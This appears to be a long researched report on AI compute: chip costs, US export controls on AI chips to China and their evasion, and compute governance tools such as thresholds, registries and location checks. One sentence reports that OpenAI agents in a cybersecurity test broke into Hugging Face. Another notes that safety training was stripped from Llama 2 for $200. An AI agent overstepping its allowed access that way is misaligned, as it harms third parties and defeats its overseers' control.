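The price per hour can be much higher when chips are scarce. Anthropic's payments for Colossus 1 and part of a second site come to at most about $7.80 per chip-hour. At that price, the run in the example would cost up to $540 million, although some of the chips at those sites are faster than the ones in the example. The final run is also only part of the expense. The AI Now Institute estimated that GPT-4's final run cost around $50 million, but thought the total, including trial runs, was probably over $100 million.

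Buying the hardware takes far more money than renting it. At the H100's original price of $34,000, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, not including the buildings, cables and power supply. A buyer who needs the chips for one month of the year also has to find work for them during the other eleven. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use them for their existing cloud customers and their own products, while universities and start-ups had neither and so rented.

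### Cloud companies invest in AI developers

Cloud companies often signed contracts with AI developers that had nothing to sell yet, offering them computing power at a steep discount and sometimes an investment as well. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, then invested another $10 billion in 2023. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2023 it paid $300 million for about a tenth of Anthropic, and Amazon later agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Much of this money went back to the cloud companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by the AI Now Institute, found that some AI companies had spent more than 80% of their capital on compute.

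Nvidia had a reason to favor smaller cloud firms, because its largest customers were designing chips to replace its own. It gave smaller firms early access to the H100 and invested $100 million in one of them, CoreWeave, which then borrowed $2.3 billion using its Nvidia chips as collateral. Microsoft was itself short of chips and rented computing power from CoreWeave. More firms came to own AI chips, but Nvidia had considerable influence over which ones did.

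Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly and would probably have one or a few producers. Training is a fixed cost, while each extra answer costs little. A $140 million training run comes to $140 per user for a company with a million users and $1.40 for one with 100 million, so the larger company can charge less. It can also sell the same model to hospitals, banks and software firms. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among weaker models, which need fewer chips and less specialised engineers.

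So far the market has a few producers, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all selling frontier models in 2026. One likely reason is that serving users costs more than the argument assumes. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, and a company that must add chips as it gains customers benefits less from its size than one that only has to recover the cost of training. While chips are scarce, no company can get enough to serve the whole market, which protects existing competitors from one another but also makes it harder for new ones to enter.

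### Universities fall behind

A university team built AlexNet. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined who published AI research before and after AlexNet's success, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It estimated what would have happened without the rise of deep learning, the method behind AlexNet, from conferences in other areas of computer science that deep learning had hardly affected.

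Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked from 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked from 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap between large firms and lower-ranked universities partly to a "compute divide", because the firms published more on deep learning, which needs expensive hardware.

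Lower-ranked universities clearly lost ground in the publication figures, but the evidence that compute was the cause is indirect. Firms also had private data and could pay salaries universities could not match. They hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Top universities gained even though they also lacked large computing clusters, partly because companies chose to work with them.

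Later surveys differ on how much a lack of computing power constrains researchers. For a 2023 report, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and more of them would have spent extra money on people than on computing power. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five. Both results make sense if many AI projects need only a few chips while those that train large models need thousands. The AI Now Institute reported in 2023 that the biggest academic model of recent years had used 1% as much compute as the biggest industrial one.

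The institute also argued that compute shapes which ideas researchers pursue. It drew on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds because it suits the available machines. Companies that have paid for huge data centres have a reason to promote methods that need them. This is plausible, but the scaling laws suggest a simpler explanation, that large models became popular because they predicted text better.

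### The falling cost of a given capability

Frontier training runs became more expensive, while older results became much cheaper to repeat. OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training a program to match AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. At the historical rate of improvement, chips would have become about 11 times as efficient over the same period. Multiplied together, these gains would make AlexNet's result nearly 500 times cheaper to reproduce. Anson Ho and colleagues later estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

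In May 2023 a leaked memo by a Google engineer argued that such progress left Google and OpenAI with no lasting advantage. It cited small, cheap models such as Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had trained on the answers of an OpenAI model. Vipra and Korinek replied that these imitations handled ordinary questions well but lacked the breadth of the originals. The memo's argument looks stronger now that, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matches or beats leading commercial models on tests of long programming tasks, at about a sixth of the price.

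Someone still has to pay to train open-weight models, even though their users don't. Reflection needed more than 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to train Beam, which is open-weight. More efficient methods also help the companies that already have the most compute. If two developers adopt the same improvement and one has ten times as many chips, it can still train with ten times the compute. How much this matters depends on the work. A company that sorts invoices can wait a year for a cheap model that does the job, but a bank that needs to find flaws in its software before attackers do may not be able to wait.

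## United States export controls on AI chips, October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. Officials said they wanted to keep advanced AI from China's armed forces and weapons designers. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader goal three weeks earlier, saying the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has rewritten the rules repeatedly since, often because Nvidia or its Chinese customers had found a legal way around them.

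The rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American licence if its makers used American software or machinery. Every advanced chip factory uses such tools, so TSMC has to follow BIS's rules in Taiwan.

### Limits on speed and the chips designed to fit under them

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits. One was a score for arithmetic speed:

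processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The October 2022 controls applied to chips that reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second on the links that carry data to other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400. It later slowed the H100's links in the same way to make the H800. Both new chips did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. Slower links lengthen a training run because the chips must keep exchanging results, but good programmers can avoid much of this delay.

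The same rule restricted sales of chipmaking machines to advanced Chinese factories. It also stopped Americans from working for those factories without a licence, much as Parliament once forbade British craftsmen to emigrate. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar limits on machines in 2023. The Dutch government had already refused to let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

BIS closed the gap for the A800 and H800 in October 2023. Its revised text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the test of link speed, so a data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were. For weaker chips BIS added a second measure:

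performance density = processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Without it, a designer could have sold several small chips, each under the limit, for use side by side. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the package as an effort to close loopholes. The package also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

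| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Measure that covered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | October 2022 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | October 2022 rule |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | October 2023 rule |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | April 2025 order |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the new limits. The rule covered chips of its density that scored 2,400 or more, and the H20 scored 2,368. It did arithmetic at 15% of the H100's speed but moved data to and from memory faster, so it is poor for training but good for inference, where the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese firms bought roughly 1.5 million H20s for almost $18 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). They count as only 220,000 H100-equivalents, which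 understates their value for inference.

### The diffusion rule

By late 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was paying more attention to what Chinese chipmakers could produce themselves. In December its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs. BIS also added 140 organisations involved in making advanced chips to its Entity List, which bars sales to named buyers without a licence, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Analysts had just found a processor made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, China's leading designer, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. The following January, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing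 Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise.

The Biden administration's last rule on chips, also from January 2025, covered the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely.
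- About 120 others, among them India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, had national quotas of roughly 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and approved companies could exceed it.
- China, Russia and other states under an American arms embargo remained shut out.

American cloud companies could get approval to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. The rule also introduced the first control on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful closed models.

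Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies had objected to losing sales, and allies in the middle group to their placement. The rule's text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, which left companies unsure about older guidance that it had incorporated.

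### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government decided to allow the sales. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from them. No published regulation set out that arrangement, and critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

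Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the processing power of the H20, in return for a 25% share for the government. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that the exports will not cause shortages for American customers. The total performance of the chips sold to China may not exceed half that of the same product line sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go on to China, and bringing them into the country for testing let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. The buyer must also show that it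 can prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

Nvidia was restarting production of the H200 for China by March 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. Beijing was partly responsible. According to press reports in January, officials were telling Chinese companies to buy the H200 only when they had to.

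### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy a chip could usually rent one in another country. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal account repeated by Fortune (2025), engineers from China flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

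A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers data centres anywhere that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in a country under arms embargo or in Macau. A Malaysian data centre with a large Chinese tenant is therefore covered. Press accounts of the rule differ, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes limits on data centres located in the embargoed countries.

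BIS still does not treat renting out computing power as an export, and controls the chips instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre with large Chinese tenants. A data centre's owner also needs one to bring in such a tenant after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such tenants must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, so an operator has to know what its tenant is running as well as who the tenant is.

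The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s at 15,832 units each, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, so the limit rules out frontier training at a single site. A company might still rent just under 760 chips at each of several unconnected sites, though it could not easily combine them for one large run.

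The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also makes it harder for factories and packaging firms to clear an advanced processor from designers in restricted countries, and it removes the diffusion rule from the regulations. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or licence requirements of their own.

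John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges. ("Super Intelligence" is now the federal government's official term for AI.) Morrison Foerster warns that the text also contains contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal.

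Its effects came quickly. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, banks froze loans, and some data centre owners with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. The paper also identifies a remaining gap, since a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use directly.

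### How many chips reached China anyway

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. China had acquired roughly 1.2 million more through legal imports or domestic production, so smuggled chips could make up from a fifth to more than half of its total.

The researchers approached the number from two directions. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, and corrected the total:

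chips diverted to China = alleged chips × share of the allegations that is true ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

The allegations total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from one American case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The researchers assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, discounted the weaker allegations, and reached a median estimate of 530,000.

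Their other estimate started from the Chinese black market:

chips resold in China = number of dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers

Reporters had found several dozen dealers in 2024, each of which could have sold from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With four-fifths of the chips passing through dealers, the median estimate was 700,000 chips. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and gave more weight to the first because it relies on indictments with specific quantities.

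Epoch AI's estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is unknown. Epoch AI chose its figure for that rate partly by looking at how often the authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a guide to chip smuggling. The ranges of two other public estimates overlap with Epoch AI's, but this gives less support than it would if the estimates were independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its figure of 452,000 on an earlier one from CNAS, and Epoch AI also took its model of the dealers from CNAS.

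Customs data provide a more independent check. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade would pay for about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is a little over a quarter of the median estimate, which is consistent with that estimate but doesn't prove it. Nanos and colleagues found a larger mismatch with Taiwan. China recorded 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded sending there, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests AI hardware. Some of the trade in 2026 could be licensed H200s, but not much if Grunewald's count is right.

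Other investigators think the public record shows only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, examined six months of government records and counted only the chips named in them, so it expects the true total to be higher. Nanos and colleagues estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which is about a million chips if each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. They sell the underlying data and have published only part of it.

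Nvidia disputes some of the smuggling allegations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Supermicro allegations are harder to rebut because the servers, which reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok, would have needed over 100 megawatts of power, while all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred.

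Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The controls have therefore leaked badly, but they still hinder buyers. Smuggled chips sell for perhaps 50% to 100% above the manufacturer's price, compared with the 25% that smugglers of British cotton machinery charged. Dealers also sell chips by the hundred, so a buyer can't easily obtain 100,000 identical ones for one data centre.

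### Huawei's output

A common objection to the controls is that they gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese technology companies preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to buy Huawei's until American rules left them no choice. The sales Nvidia loses to Huawei help pay for Huawei's next designs, and programmers who learn Huawei's tools become less dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made this argument for years. He has an obvious interest in it, but Belgian machine makers grew in the same way in the 1830s, when Britain restricted machinery exports.

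So far the replacement is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia's output is growing so fast that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on its Ascend chips, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

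These figures reflect other export controls as well as the chip ban. Huawei no longer lacks demand, but its supply problem has worsened because it can't buy ASML's best machines and TSMC is barred from manufacturing for it. The controls on machines and memory probably hold Huawei back more than the controls on finished chips, and would do so even if Nvidia could sell freely. Other Chinese firms also make AI chips, so the national total is somewhat higher than Huawei's.

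Open sales would not necessarily have stopped China from building its own chip industry either. China set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first limits on AI chips. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Both decisions show that China has its own reasons for pursuing self-sufficiency, though years of sudden changes to American rules have surely strengthened them.

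It is harder to say how much compute China would have without the controls. The two countries' listed capacity was almost equal in January 2022, and China now has about 10% of the compute added since then. Part of that gap would have opened anyway, because American companies spent far more on data centres after the release of ChatGPT. But the prices Chinese buyers pay smugglers show that demand for chips in China is much greater than the legal supply.

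### DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek had reported a month earlier that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, used 2,048 H800s for less than two months and cost $5.6 million at rental prices. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient.

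V3 really was cheap to train. A rough formula gives the computation for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B, a model of similar ability. DeepSeek adopted some of its methods in direct response to the controls. For example, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic over the chip's slowed links.

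This doesn't show that export controls had failed. Nvidia sold the H800 legally, so V3 is evidence of a weakness in the 2022 rule, which BIS had since corrected. The $5.6 million also left out salaries, failed experiments and the chips themselves, which would have cost about $70 million at the H100's original price. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3 cost about what the steady fall in training costs would predict, and that the first company to demonstrate the expected saving happened to be Chinese. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Amodei's view fits the estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months.

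DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. In February 2025 DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new payments from developers because it had too few servers to meet demand. A chip shortage can push engineers to use chips more efficiently and still leave them worse off, especially as DeepSeek published its methods and American firms with more chips could copy them. The November 2026 threshold would also have mattered to a company in DeepSeek's position, because the run that produced V3 would have taken about five months on 760 rented H100s.

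Chinese developers still seem to want Nvidia's hardware. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### Lost sales and American discretion

China accounted for $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue, about 13% of the total, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. By October 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Lost revenue can reduce spending on research, a complaint that American exporters also made under CoCom.

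The loss is smaller than it looks while chips are scarce. Memory and packaging limit how many AI chips Nvidia can deliver, so a chip it can't sell in China usually goes to a buyer elsewhere. Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled in the same financial year. The loss would grow if demand fell and chips sat unsold. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) favour some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests, and they doubt that politicians have thought through the consequences.

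Critics outside the United States object more to who makes the decisions than to the cost. Under CoCom, any of the 17 member governments could veto an exception, whereas the United States alone writes the rules on AI chips and can change them at short notice. It banned sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, and by August it had allowed them again for a fee. The diffusion rule would have set a quota for Poland, a NATO member that had broken no rule. The November 2026 rule lets an American cloud company ship chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company there has to apply for one.

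Defenders reply that most of these countries can still buy chips, and that requiring a licence is reasonable where diversion is common. This argument is persuasive for Malaysia and Thailand, where investigators have traced large quantities of missing hardware. It doesn't explain the exemption for American companies very well. These companies may be easier to supervise, but the exemption also steers customers in five countries, home to about 600 million people, towards renting chips from American firms.

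### China's countermeasures

China has responded by restricting mineral exports. From August 2023 exporters needed a licence for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and in optical equipment. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its limits on memory, China banned sales of both metals and of antimony to the United States. It added seven rare earths to its licensing system in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, and several carmakers soon halted production for lack of rare-earth magnets.

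In October 2025 China announced its most far-reaching export control, modelled on the American rule for foreign-made chips. Products made anywhere would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and officials would review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. At the end of that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended the new rule for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. By threatening rare earth supplies, China had won a larger concession within weeks than the United States had won from it with any export control on chips.

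Beijing has also restricted what Chinese companies buy. In 2023 it barred the American memory maker Micron from important infrastructure projects. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a back door, which Nvidia denied. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips if construction was less than 30% complete. Such orders guarantee sales for Huawei and its smaller rivals, but because Huawei makes so few chips, they also leave Chinese developers with less compute than American rules would allow.

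China has also had trouble enforcing its own export bans. After it stopped selling antimony to the United States, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped, apparently because Chinese supplies were arriving through those countries.

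## Using control of chips to govern AI, 2023 to 2026

Export controls keep chips from particular buyers. Compute governance aims more broadly to use control or knowledge of chips and data centres to regulate how anyone develops AI, including American companies. It became federal policy in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the government. Four months later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the case for going much further. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked at universities and research institutes.

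### Why chips are the easiest input to regulate

A government that wants to oversee AI could try to regulate data, algorithms, engineers or chips. Sastry and colleagues favour chips for four reasons. Large AI data centres are detectable, since they use a great deal of power and thousands of specialised chips. Chips are excludable, because suppliers can refuse to deliver them, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm after publishing it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, a handful of companies make nearly all of them, so a government can regulate the supply through those companies.

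The paper describes three uses for this control. Governments could gain visibility, for example by finding out who has enough chips to train a frontier model. They could change how chips are allocated, perhaps by giving medical researchers subsidised computing time. And they could improve enforcement by having cloud companies cut off a developer that breaks safety rules.

Most regulation deals with the harm a product does in use, but Sastry and colleagues think frontier AI also needs rules on development. One copy of a finished model runs on few chips, so a regulator could not find every copy after a theft or a public release. A model can also do damage before its developer sells it. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

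### Thresholds in law

A training threshold sorts models by the number of operations used to train them. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Law; duties began in August 2025 and fines in August 2026 |
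| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Law since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the federal government, share results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

None of these measures limits the size of a training run. In Europe, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can add smaller models or change the threshold without new legislation. In California, the duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

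A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so even the European threshold exempts nearly all universities and start-ups. The thresholds also miss small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any earlier method, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. The executive order therefore set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but California's law has no equivalent. Modifying an existing model can be cheaper still. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat.

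### Customer checks, registries and location

Thresholds depend on developers reporting their own training runs honestly. A regulator could check the reports against information from the companies that supply the chips.

Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are one source of information about how chips are used. Under "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, a cloud company would verify the identity of anyone renting a large cluster and report very large jobs. It could identify those jobs from the chip-hours it already records for billing, without reading the customer's data. Executive Order 14110 called for such checks on foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The export rule of November 2026 has a narrower effect, since data centre operators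 must know whether their large tenants are Chinese to comply. A general duty to check customers is still a proposal in the United States. Customers could evade such a duty by splitting their work among several cloud companies or moving it to a country without similar rules.

A chip registry would record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and every time it changes hands. Auditors could then visit a data centre and compare its chips with the registry. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to forge, perhaps based on tiny manufacturing differences that work like a fingerprint. The task is manageable because AI chips are rare. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

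A registry would have made the estimates of chip smuggling much less uncertain, but no international registry exists. Whoever ran one would hold a list of the world's most important AI sites. Spies would want that list, and Sastry and colleagues also worry about how corrupt or oppressive governments might use it.

Location verification would show whether a chip is still in the country that bought it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

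greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away and cannot be in mainland China. A slower response proves little, because the network may be busy. The method also does not show who is renting the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on export-controlled chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install.

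Sastry and colleagues also consider chips that need a digital licence from a regulator and slow down or stop when it expires. They call these licences highly speculative and warn that hackers could use them to shut down computing infrastructure. Foreign buyers might refuse these chips, given that China questioned Nvidia about a possible back door in the H20.

### Caps and pauses

No government has capped the size of training runs, and talks between Washington and Beijing have not produced a cap. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations,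 about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4.

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to enforce a limit. Chipmakers could let chips communicate at full speed within a fixed group but only slowly with chips outside it, so that nobody could combine many groups for one large run. Or chips could refuse a large job until several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Some nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard. Requiring several approvals would stop one reckless developer, but it would also let any signatory block useful research.

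Governments could also slow the whole field by limiting chip production. That would raise prices, which would hurt the buyers who can least afford chips. A "compute reserve" would avoid some of this by buying most new AI chips at market price and releasing them when its officials judged that safety work had kept up. In one example, the reserve fills half of each order and keeps the other half for at least six months. The public would bear the loss as the stored chips aged and lost value, and the officials would have great power over an entire industry.

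Any international cap would need inspectors who could recognise training. Sastry and colleagues suggest looking at network traffic, since chips that serve users constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips used for training mostly read local data. This test has probably become less reliable, because reinforcement learning involves so much inference that from outside it looks much like serving users.

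### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Sastry and colleagues expected fixed thresholds to go out of date and recommended reviewing them at least once a year. If the compute needed for a given result has kept halving every eight months, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take less than 4 × 10^24 in December 2026, which is below even the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3 also falls below that threshold, though it is about as capable as Llama 3 405B, which is well above it.

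On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25, so compute for these models grew less than fivefold in more than three years. This weakens the usual defence of thresholds, shared by Sastry and colleagues, that the best models will keep using more compute and so stay above the line. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, McCandlish warned that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, that tenfold cut makes up for only about 27 months of progress.

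*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the disclosure is also bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring large clusters. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in under ten months. They would need about 15 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use. However, McCandlish said "most" models, and a reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest may have used more computation.

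A small hidden cluster may also benefit less from new methods than these averages suggest. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements that greatly help large training runs do little for small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

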